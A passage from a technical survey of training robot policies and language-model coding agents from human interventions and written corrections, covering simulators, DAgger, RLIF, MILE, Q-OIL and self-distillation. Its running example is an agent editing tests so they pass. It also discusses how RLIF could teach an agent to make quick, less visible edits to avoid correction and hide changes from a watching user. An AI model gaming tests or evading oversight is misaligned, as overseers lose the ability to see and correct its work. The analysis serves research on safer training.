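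The two older simulators failed in different ways. In 96% of its replays, the SWE-Together simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. The SWE-INTERACT simulator more often asked for too much, and 70% of its replays included a request the real user never made. Training with the first might teach an agent that some unwanted actions are acceptable, and training with the second might teach it to do unnecessary work.

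### Results for current models

The agents in InterruptBench, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT are all at least a generation old. The closest results for recent models come from *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated user responds to test results after each turn. Claude Opus 5 solved 25.0% of the 72 tasks after one turn, 56.9% after two and 80.6% after eight. GPT-6-Astra started lower, at 12.5%, and finished highest, at 81.9%. Recent agents can evidently make good use of feedback, although some of the gain comes from information they didn't have at first. In 22 of the tasks, the user raises a second problem later.

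The simulated user in UserSWE can also be vague or wrong. Of 13,530 real sessions in which the agent changed code, only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. Wu, Luo and colleagues compared a simulated user who was always clear and correct with one who varied as real users do. They scored each task from 0 to 1, with more credit for finishing in fewer turns. With the realistic user, GPT-6-Astra's score fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, but Kimi K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. If a programmer says "fix the parser" when the bug is elsewhere, an agent that follows the correction will produce a poor training example.

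### What simulated corrections can replace

Simulation can provide the uninterrupted run that real logs lack. In the parser task, a developer with a simulated user can run the agent from step 14 both with and without the correction to see whether the correction helped. Repeating this with every new version of the agent keeps the data on-policy. The developer can also collect corrections of dangerous actions without risking anyone's files.

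The existing simulators are less useful for studying interruptions. The SWE-Together user can speak only after the agent finishes a turn, and the SWE-INTERACT user only when the agent sends a message, so both push back only after a turn. InterruptBench interrupts agents mid-task, but at a point fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent is doing. None simulates a person who stops the agent because they see it start to edit the tests, so they can't show whether an agent would learn to hide such edits from someone watching.

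Simulated users also can't reveal preferences that nobody has recorded. The simulator in SWE-WhatIf ignores anything the original user never reacted to and treats whatever they didn't object to as accepted. It also reads every tool call, which few real users do. When 16 people reviewed simulations of themselves, they marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three of them said the simulated user kept insisting on a point that they would have dropped.

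Real sessions are still valuable when a developer trains mainly on simulated ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that simulators based on real human behaviour produced substantially better assistants than models told to play a user. A developer could use simulation to teach an agent how to respond to corrections, but would still need real people to learn which corrections people make.

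## Training on interventions in robotics and control

The simplest way to teach a policy from a person is to record them doing the task and train the policy to imitate them. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Its main weakness is that the policy learns only from states the person reached. A mistake may take the policy to a state the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

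Ross, Gordon and Bagnell demonstrated this with two video games in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In a racing game, the expert's laps were so alike that training on more of them did not stop the learner's kart from falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the learner often got stuck against one. A coding agent would have the same problem if it learned only from skilled programmers, whose sessions are unlikely to contain a half-rewritten test suite that needs restoring.

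The damage grows quickly with the length of the task. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell had derived a bound that is quadratic in the number of steps T:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost of a task, with each step costing between 0 and 1. π* is the expert's policy, and ε is the probability that the learned policy π chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert would reach. The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can raise the cost of every later step. If ε is 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.4 over 20 steps and at most 10 over 100 steps.

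### DAgger and its human-gated version

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the states that the learner reaches. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first policy to imitate the recordings.
2. The current policy attempts the task while the developer records every state it reaches.
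3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the version that performs best in validation.

After enough rounds, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states collected over N rounds, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with T. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only linearly, so a task five times as long has about five times the extra cost instead of 25 times. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better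 than before. For a coding agent, an unwanted edit is usually easy to undo, while a deleted database may not be.

In the racing game, DAgger collected one lap per round and produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds.

Step 3 is awkward for human experts. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. When the learner is driving, the vehicle doesn't respond to the expert's steering. If control switches between the two at random, the steering seems to lag and people may start to overcorrect. The resulting labels may differ from what the expert would do with full control.

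Human-gated DAgger lets a human expert decide when to take over from the learner. The learner drives until the expert sees it entering a dangerous situation. The expert then takes control, steers back to safety and lets the learner resume. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared behavioural cloning, DAgger and human-gated DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and then collected more. In the test drives, the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated DAgger policy did neither. The researchers warn that these drives were too few to be strong evidence, though human-gated DAgger also learned faster and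 more stably in simulation.

The interventions also helped predict when the car would need help. The learner consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much they disagreed each time the expert took over. They used the later takeovers to set a threshold for dangerous disagreement. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started from a state above the threshold. An agent could in principle use a similar threshold to decide when to stop and ask for help.

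### RLIF and the intervention penalty

Human-gated DAgger imitates whatever the expert does after taking over, even if the expert does it badly. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has made a useful judgement but given a poor driving lesson, since the car should have avoided the situation altogether. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore treat the decision to intervene as the training signal. Their reward rule is

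r = −1 for the step just before an intervention, and 0 for every other step

The agent receives an intervention penalty, which is a negative reward, when a person intervenes. The method alternates between two stages. In the first stage, the policy acts while a person watches and intervenes, and all the steps, including the person's own, go into a growing dataset with these rewards. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the total reward, which means being interrupted as little as possible. The algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, because the dataset includes actions taken by the person and by older versions of the policy.

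Although the penalty falls on a single step, it affects earlier steps through the value function, which estimates the total future reward:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the programmer interrupts the agent for editing the tests at step 14 and doesn't intervene again. Step 14 gets a value of −1, step 13 gets −0.9, step 12 gets −0.81, and step 9, five steps before the penalised edit, gets about −0.59. Luo and colleagues used a discount of 0.99, which would give step 9 a value of −0.95.

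Step 9 may have been harmless if, for example, the agent was only reading an error message. The algorithm can learn this from other attempts. If half the attempts that reach the same state go on to repair the parser without an interruption, the value of step 9 is about −0.30. Once the agent reliably repairs the parser, that value returns to 0. The edit to the tests keeps its value of −1, so the agent learns to avoid editing the tests but not reading the error message.

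This works only if people are more likely to intervene when the agent's action is worse. Luo and colleagues express the assumption as a rule for a simulated supervisor:

P(intervention | s) = p if Q_ref(s, a_expert) > Q_ref(s, a_agent) + δ, and 1 − p otherwise

Q_ref is the supervisor's estimate of how good an action is, δ is how much worse the agent's action must be than the expert's, and p is a number close to 1, such as 0.95. The rule separates judgement from skill, since a supervisor with an accurate Q_ref can recognise a bad action even if they can't perform a good one.

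The RLIF paper compares its method with several versions of DAgger on three simulated tasks, each with experts at three skill levels. The table shows the averages across the three experts, on a scale where 100 is the reference score for a good policy.

| Task | RLIF, supervisor reacts to bad actions | RLIF, interventions at random | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
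| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 67 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 | 51 |

RLIF's advantage was largest when the expert was poor. With an expert that scored about 15 at hopping, RLIF reached 108 and human-gated DAgger reached 25. The DAgger variants could do worse than training without corrections. Plain imitation of the initial recordings scored 65 at hopping, higher than any DAgger variant's average, probably because the variants learned to imitate the weaker experts' poor corrections.

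Luo and colleagues describe the overall gain as two- to threefold over the best DAgger variants, but their results average 1.4 to 2.1 times the score of the best variant for each task.

Random interventions usually made RLIF much worse, as expected if the timing of an intervention carries the information. The exception is hopping, where RLIF with random interventions still beat every DAgger variant on average. Some of its advantage there must have come from something other than well-timed interventions.

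RLIF also depends heavily on the supervisor's judgement, though it can tolerate a weak expert. In the walking task, the simulated supervisor's estimates came from a near-perfect walker's data, even when the expert who took over could barely walk. When the researchers used a very poor walker's data for the estimates instead, RLIF's score with the weakest expert fell from 103 to 34.

In a test with a human operator, a robot arm learned to insert a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

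### Using the moments without an intervention

RLIF gives every uninterrupted step the same reward of 0, whether the person thought the action was excellent or only just tolerable. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to extract more from these steps by modelling why people leave the robot alone, much as the earlier calculation for the parser task drew inferences from silence. Their model assumes that a person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

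P(intervention) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

Here a_h is the action the person would take, a′ is an action they expect from the robot, and E averages over those expected actions. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. If the person's action is 2 points better than what they expect from the robot, they intervene with 84% probability when c is 1, but only 16% when c is 3. The lack of an intervention is therefore weak evidence of approval when intervening takes a lot of effort.

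MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for the person's policy in the formula, and the other represents what the person expects the robot to do. The objective trains both networks to predict when the person intervened, and also trains the policy to imitate what the person did after taking over. When the person didn't intervene, training makes the policy more likely to choose the actions the person apparently expected and accepted.

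MILE was tested on a real robot that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. The robot's initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of training with MILE, each with three trajectories containing interventions, the robot reached an 80% success rate. The competing imitation methods, including human-gated DAgger, improved little.

MILE also did best, or tied for best, on four simulated tasks. This is weaker evidence, because the simulated people decided when to intervene using the same model that MILE assumes. In a more direct test with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than both a rule that always predicted none and a neural network trained only to classify interventions. But the model's predictions depend only on the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will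 recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. To make this more likely, Korkmaz and Bıyık showed participants three of the robot's attempts beforehand.

### Preferences over predicted states

A supervisor who always intervenes before the robot reaches a dangerous state leaves another gap in the training data, which will contain few examples of what to do there. The robot may still reach those states once the person stops watching.

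Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by predicting where the robot was heading. In their driving simulator, the screen shows the car's predicted path for the next ten steps, or one second. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The method then assumes that in each of the next L predicted states, the person would also prefer their own action a_h to the agent's action a_n. A single intervention therefore produces several preference labels, and the policy learns from each by minimising

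−log σ(k · [log π(a_h | s̃) − log π(a_n | s̃)])

where s̃ is a predicted state, k is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss gets smaller as the policy becomes more likely to choose the person's action over its own earlier one. Training also includes ordinary imitation of the person's actions.

A small L leaves most of the dangerous states unlabeled, but increasing L makes the labels less accurate, since a person who swerves left now wouldn't necessarily still swerve left a second later. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the policy's performance that reflects both sources of error, and found that an L of 4 worked best for driving.

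After 12 minutes of training (10,000 steps) with a human supervisor, the method completed 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the next best method. The supervisor also drove for fewer of the steps, 29% compared with 49%. In a repeat of the experiment with a simulated expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, imitation alone 42%, and preference labels alone 4%. The predicted preferences were useful, but only when the policy also learned from the supervisor's actions.

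All of these experiments took place in simulation. The method also assumes that the person's correction is right. An incorrect takeover would do more harm than in human-gated DAgger, because the method would copy the error into several predicted states.

### What prompts people to intervene

RLIF's intervention model assumes that people react to bad individual actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked this against real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The study then used separately trained policies to estimate how good each state and action was.

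The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available action, whether or not people intervened. The difference was in recent progress, which the researchers measured as the change in the state's value over the last k steps:

V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

People tended to take over when this number was close to zero or negative, meaning the robot had stalled or was moving further from success. The study's procedure may have encouraged this, since participants were watching for failure or insufficient progress. Still, if people generally behave this way, RLIF penalises the last step of a stall even though the error may have come much earlier.

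Progress predicted interventions better than action quality did, but neither predicted them well. On held-out data, the progress model predicted 61% of interventions, and 18% of its predictions were correct. The action-quality model predicted 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct. Most of what determines the exact moment of an intervention remains unexplained, as it did in the web-browsing study.

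People's corrections were also inefficient. The paths people took after intervening were an estimated 3.2 times as long as the best path, compared with 1.9 times for full demonstrations. About 30% of the human segments left the robot further from its goal than before.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning (Q-OIL), gives a small bonus b for every step the person controls, in addition to an ordinary reward for completing the task. The bonus raises the robot's estimate of the value of the person's actions, so it tries similar ones, but the task reward determines whether they were good. The policy is also trained to imitate the corrections, with a low weight.

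A simple bonus would create a new problem. Reinforcement learning passes rewards backwards, so the actions that led to the takeover would also gain value, and the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The first, Q_task, learns only from the task reward. The second, which guides the policy, learns from the target

r_task + b · 1[human in control] + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

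where the bracket is 1 if the person controls the step and 0 otherwise. Because the last term contains no bonus, the bonus stays on the step that earned it. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as they increased the bonus. As the robot improves and interventions become rare, fewer steps carry a bonus, so its influence fades.

Across simulated and real tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of competing methods, and it needed around 30% less human effort on the real robots. The largest gain was on a task where a two-armed robot put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. The robot completed the whole task in 50% of attempts after training with Q-OIL and in none after training with the strongest competing method. For pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the rates were 70% and 30%, though each comes from only ten attempts.

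In the study's simulated tasks with four human supervisors, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. This doesn't contradict RLIF's earlier success on a real robot, since the tasks and training budgets differed. The comparison is somewhat unequal because Q-OIL receives a reward for completing the task and RLIF does not. Developers of coding agents have such a reward when a task comes with reliable tests, but not in the parser example, where an agent can pass the tests by rewriting them.

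### What carries over to language-model agents

The original problem of compounding errors does carry over to language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that these agents drift further from the states seen in expert demonstrations as a trajectory goes on. In its version of DAgger, the model being trained starts the task, and a stronger model takes over partway through to finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly trains coding agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the actions of a 30-billion-parameter teacher in states that the two models reach together.

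A teacher model can label every state without fatigue or feedback from the steering, which removes the main reasons for human gating. It can probably show a coding agent how to repair a parser. But it has no information about whether a particular programmer objects to the agent editing tests, so the agent's developer still needs that programmer's correction. The correction is rarely an action that DAgger could use directly as a training label, because users mostly redirect coding agents in words and seldom take over.

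The assumption of **continuous attention** mostly fails for these agents. The robot's operator watches every step, while the user of a coding agent may be in a meeting. RLIF can still learn when the user is sometimes away. If a programmer watches 30% of the time and, when watching, always stops the agent from editing the tests, the edit's average reward is −0.3 instead of −1, which is still worse than 0 for repairing the parser. The weaker signal requires more training data, but the ranking of the two actions stays the same as long as attention doesn't depend on what the agent does.

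MILE would have more trouble because it treats an absent user's silence as partial approval, so it would make the agent more likely to repeat edits the user didn't watch. A developer could exclude steps from training if the user was probably away, or have the intervention model account for the probability that the user was watching.

**Quick reactions** are also uncommon. Kelly and colleagues say that human-gated DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. In robotics, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions significantly affected how well the robots learned, and gives operators a protocol for when to step in and when to let the robot explore. Users of coding agents follow no such protocol, and they usually object only after the agent's turn is over. RLIF would then put the full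 penalty on the last action of the turn, which might be a harmless test run or a summary of the work.

Two recent robotics methods try to handle late interventions. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before a takeover, with the largest share on the last one. It also penalises only a limited number of takeovers per attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who intervenes once accumulated error passes a threshold, which is higher for a distracted supervisor than for a focused one. The method then turns these interventions into preferences between pairs of behaviours.

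Neither approach fits a coding agent well without changes. The step that caused the problem may be dozens of actions before the complaint, with many good actions in between, so a penalty that grows towards the end of the turn would fall on the wrong ones. Attempting the same task hundreds of times lets a robot's algorithm correct such errors by learning which steps lead to interventions. But a coding session usually happens once, with its own files and user, so the developer has to either rely on the model to generalise between similar situations in different sessions, or rerun the task in a copy of the project with a simulated user.

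The prediction step in Cai and colleagues' method has a similar difficulty. It repeats one steering action for ten steps, which is reasonable for one second of driving, but repeating the same file edit ten times would not give a useful prediction. A developer could instead let the agent continue from step 14 in a copy of the project and apply the programmer's preference to the later states where the agent edits more tests. The method would still need a check that the correction makes sense in each of those states.

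The most important assumption for RLIF is that **the policy cannot influence the supervisor**. Its theoretical analysis assumes a fixed rule for when the supervisor intervenes, but the dog-training experiment showed that real supervisors judge a move partly by the learner's earlier behavior. Because RLIF also keeps old steps with their original rewards, its dataset can contain the same contradictions as a pooled log of corrections.

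The agent's behaviour can also affect whether anyone intervenes. A robot arm has few ways to do this because it works in full view of its operator, but a coding agent has more, such as editing the tests in one quick command. If a programmer would catch slower, visible edits 30% of the time and the quick command 5% of the time, the average penalties are −0.3 and −0.05, so RLIF would teach the agent to avoid correction.

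## Training language-model agents on corrections in words

RLIF learns only from the fact that a person intervened, and most of the other robotics methods also learn from what the person did with the controls. A language model can read a correction written in words. In the parser example, a developer could train the agent on the programmer's sentence, "leave the tests alone, fix the parser", in several ways, some of which use much more of the sentence than others.

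### Four ways to use one correction

Suppose the log contains the state at step 14, the test edit the agent had begun, the programmer's sentence, and the parser repair that followed.

The simplest option is to fine-tune the model on the repair. The developer deletes the programmer's sentence from the record and trains the model to produce the repair without it, by minimising −log π(a⁺ | s₁₄), where a⁺ is the first action of the repair and s₁₄ is the state at step 14. This loss has no term for the test edit, which becomes less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

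A preference pair adds the rejected action, a⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π(a⁺ | s₁₄) / π_ref(a⁺ | s₁₄)) − log(π(a⁻ | s₁₄) / π_ref(a⁻ | s₁₄))])

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, β sets how strongly the preference counts, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both actions start from the same state, so the pair isolates the step where the two courses of action diverge.

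These two options share a practical problem. The agent wrote the repair after reading the correction, so its message may begin with "You're right, I'll leave the tests alone". If the developer deletes the correction but keeps that opening, training on it would teach the agent to acknowledge corrections nobody made. The developer has to cut such remarks or have the model rewrite the repair.

A scalar penalty, as in RLIF, gives step 14 a reward of −1. It doesn't require the human to supply a corrected action, so it also works when the human stops the agent without explanation. But it ignores what the human said, so an agent could avoid the penalty by deleting the failing tests instead of rewriting them.

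Hindsight distillation uses the human's correction as a hint. The developer shows the model the correction along with the earlier context and measures how this changes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote. The developer then trains the model to move towards those new probabilities when the hint is absent. This method uses the content of the correction and doesn't need a successful repair, but it works only as well as the model understands the correction.

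### Labels from real coding sessions

The largest test on real agent sessions uses good and bad labels and discards most of what users said. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the company that develops the Qwen models, uses 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant. A language model read each user reply and labelled the assistant's preceding work as positive, neutral or negative. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers usually just moved on to the next request.

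The study compares three ways of training on these sessions. Plain fine-tuning imitates everything the assistant wrote. Reweighted fine-tuning also imitates everything, but gives slightly more weight to praised work and slightly less to criticised work. The third method, Span-KTO, can push the model away from criticised work. For each stretch of work S that received a positive or negative label, it calculates

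r(S) = Σ [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)]

where the sum runs over the tokens yₜ in the stretch. This measures how much more likely the model has become to produce that work since training began. Training raises r for praised work and lowers it for criticised work, while the model imitates neutral work as usual.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, it solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning and about 55% for reweighting. On an internal benchmark it solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. These benchmarks mostly measure whether the code works, so the gains show that user reactions can make an agent more competent, but are weaker evidence that it learned what users want. On the one benchmark that tests how well an agent follows the instructions it operates under, Span-KTO scored 67.4% and reweighting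 67.0%.

The results of reweighting depended heavily on the weight chosen. With a weight of 0.8 on criticised work, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and discarding criticised work lowered it to 37.2%. This is probably because criticised work contains many good steps. Each label covers everything the assistant did in response to one message, so in the parser task a complaint would count against the thirteen sensible steps as well as the test edit. Span-KTO has the same limitation, though it is less affected by it.

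### Hindsight distillation from ordinary chats

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's reply to judge each token separately. Their method relies on something models can already do, which is to improve an answer after reading a complaint about it. It works as follows:

1. The model gives a response y to a conversation x.
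2. The user replies with a message o.
3. The developer shows the same model x and o together, with an instruction to use the later message as guidance, and records the probability it now gives each token of y.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without o, towards the ones it gave with o.

The model acts as its own teacher, so researchers call this self-distillation. Each token yᵢ gets an advantage of

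Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the response before that token. Suppose that at step 14 the agent wrote the name of a test file, a token that had a probability of 0.20. If the probability falls to 0.02 once the model has read "leave the tests alone, fix the parser", the advantage is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. A token whose probability doubles gets about +0.7, and one that the correction doesn't affect gets 0. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a sentence. When the user complains, the penalty falls on the extra words.

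The method saves compute because the model never has to write a better answer. But the researchers' experiments score only one token at each position, rather than every token the model might have written. If the agent only ever edits the tests, a correction can make those edits less likely, but the parser repair gains only part of the probability they lose. The agent has to try the repair before training can reinforce it directly.

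Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets those replies, the advantage of a whole response equals the user's hidden reward for it, apart from a normalising term. Real users don't satisfy those assumptions, so the experiments matter more than this result.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection of real chats filtered for signs of user feedback. These yielded about 50,000 user replies. The table shows results for two of the models. For the larger of the two, it also shows results from training on 14,000 unfiltered chats.

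| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, after unfiltered chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
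| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every benchmark after training on filtered chats. The smaller one improved a lot on general requests but got worse at hard maths and coding, and so did the larger one after training on unfiltered chats. Two models from another family, Olmo, gained less than one point on most benchmarks. The decline in maths and coding is small, but those are the skills closest to what a coding agent needs.

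The chats came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the trained models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same responses made Qwen3-4B worse on every benchmark, with its score falling to 18.9 on general requests and 73.2 on instruction following, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers. User replies unrelated to the previous answer did little harm. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", for example, the advantages stayed close to zero.

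These were chats, not long agent tasks. In a chat, the user's reply usually concerns the answer directly above it, while a correction in an agent task may concern a much earlier step. In the parser task, the developer could place the programmer's sentence at the start of the session as a hint and rescore all fourteen steps, which might catch a faulty plan formed at step 11. But the hint "fix the parser" reveals where the bug is, so the model would give lower scores to running the tests and reading the errors. Training could then make those useful steps less likely and teach the agent to guess.

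### How noisy user replies are

The modest gains may also reflect the quality of the replies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers for chats in which users had complained, working from either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. Then they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers.

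On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints gave better results in three of four comparisons and about the same result in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four. For example, with complaints from one dataset, the model Vicuna scored 23.4, against 28.0 without them and 26.0 before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which can hurt when the request already says exactly what the user wants.

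Training on praise can be worse than ignoring it. In one of the two datasets, Liu and colleagues found that many users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to do something harmful and encouraging it when it complied.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest, and that part of the problem is the evaluation. They had two models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. On real chats, the larger model resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong model to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one with feedback had resolved the issue. It preferred the revision with feedback in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and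 54% for the smaller one.

This is a serious warning for anyone who uses a language model to judge whether training on corrections worked, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Another model judged whether a revision had resolved the issue by checking whether it addressed the feedback, which favours revisions written with the feedback in view. On real chats, its judgments agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher (0.81) on answers where the researchers had planted the error. On those answers, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%, so the benefit seems real. The study doesn't test whether the benefit persists after training.

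Correct feedback from one user may not apply to others. In the real chats, a model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. By contrast, the judge in *The Verification Horizon* considered 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable. The two findings are compatible, because asking for a vegan recipe is reasonable even though the model shouldn't give everyone vegan recipes. The same is true of a programmer's rule about one project's tests, which a developer may do better to store in that user's memory than to train into a shared model.

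### Extracting scores and hints with a judge

One way to deal with noisy replies is to have another model interpret them first. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that keep learning while people use them. After each action, a judge model reads what happened next, such as a user's reply, a test result or an error message, and extracts two signals from it.

The evaluative signal is a score of +1, −1 or 0, decided by a majority of several votes. To get the directive signal, the judge decides whether the reply contains a meaningful correction and, if so, condenses it into a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint, while "leave the tests alone, fix the parser" should produce both.

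Training combines the two in one loss:

L = w₁ · L_score + w₂ · L_hint

Both weights are 1 by default. L_score is a standard reinforcement learning loss that makes well-scored actions more likely. L_hint is a distillation loss in which the model given the hint is the teacher. Almost every action gets a score, but a score is a single number for the whole action. Hints are rarer but provide much more information, since they adjust the probabilities token by token.

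A bad hint can make this training unstable, because it may lead the teacher to favour tokens that the agent would almost never write. The system therefore compares several candidate hints. For each position in the agent's response, it lists the four most likely tokens with the hint and the four most likely without it, then counts how many appear in both lists. It picks the hint with the largest overlap. It also limits how much one token can change the model. In the tests with personal agents, the limit on the change in log-probability was 1, so the earlier value of −2.3 would count as −1.

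Choosing hints by overlap risks favoring ones that change nothing, since those overlap perfectly. If the agent strongly expects to edit the tests, "be careful with the tests" may be chosen over "repair the parser instead". Selection still helped in practice. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the agent needed about 12.5 sessions to learn its users' preferences with selected hints, 16.1 with random hints and 15.8 when trained on scores alone, so random hints were no better than none.

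Those results come from simulations in which a language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used the agent for work based on school maths problems. The student disliked answers that looked AI-written, such as those with bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. The measure was the number of sessions before the agent's first response met the user's preference three times in a row.

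| Average sessions needed, 4-billion-parameter model | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores what it learns in memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beat using either one alone. Training on hints alone was very slow, which fits how rare they are. But when each user had their own model, training was hardly faster than a memory system that leaves the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that memory takes up space in the context of every later request, while training doesn't.

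All three preferences were also simple. The system could check the teaching assistant's preference by counting tokens and the teacher's by looking for phrases such as "well done!". A preference about when an agent may edit tests depends on the situation and is harder to infer from a few corrections. Simulated users may also state such preferences badly. *TellOnce*, which stores corrections in memory, compared its simulated users with five real researchers. The simulator recognised 95% of the moments that called for a correction, but its feedback expressed the right preference only 67% of the time.

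Wang and colleagues also applied the method to agents that use tools to solve maths problems, and it beat training on final results alone. The judge drew its hints from tool outputs, so this test did not measure the effect of human corrections.

### What a useful hint contains

Developers can sometimes choose what the hint says, and its form matters a great deal. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems in three ways. The first used only a reward for correct answers. The second used self-distillation with a full reference solution as the hint. In the third, a larger model wrote the hint as a critique that followed the small model's own attempt, copying each correct step word for word and rewriting the wrong ones.

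The model attempted each of 30 test problems twelve times. It got 19.7% of attempts right after training on the reward, 30.6% after training with reference solutions and 35.8% after training with critiques. The researchers used the same 30 problems to pick the best point in training for each method, so all three figures are probably too high, and the gap between reference solutions and critiques may be partly luck.

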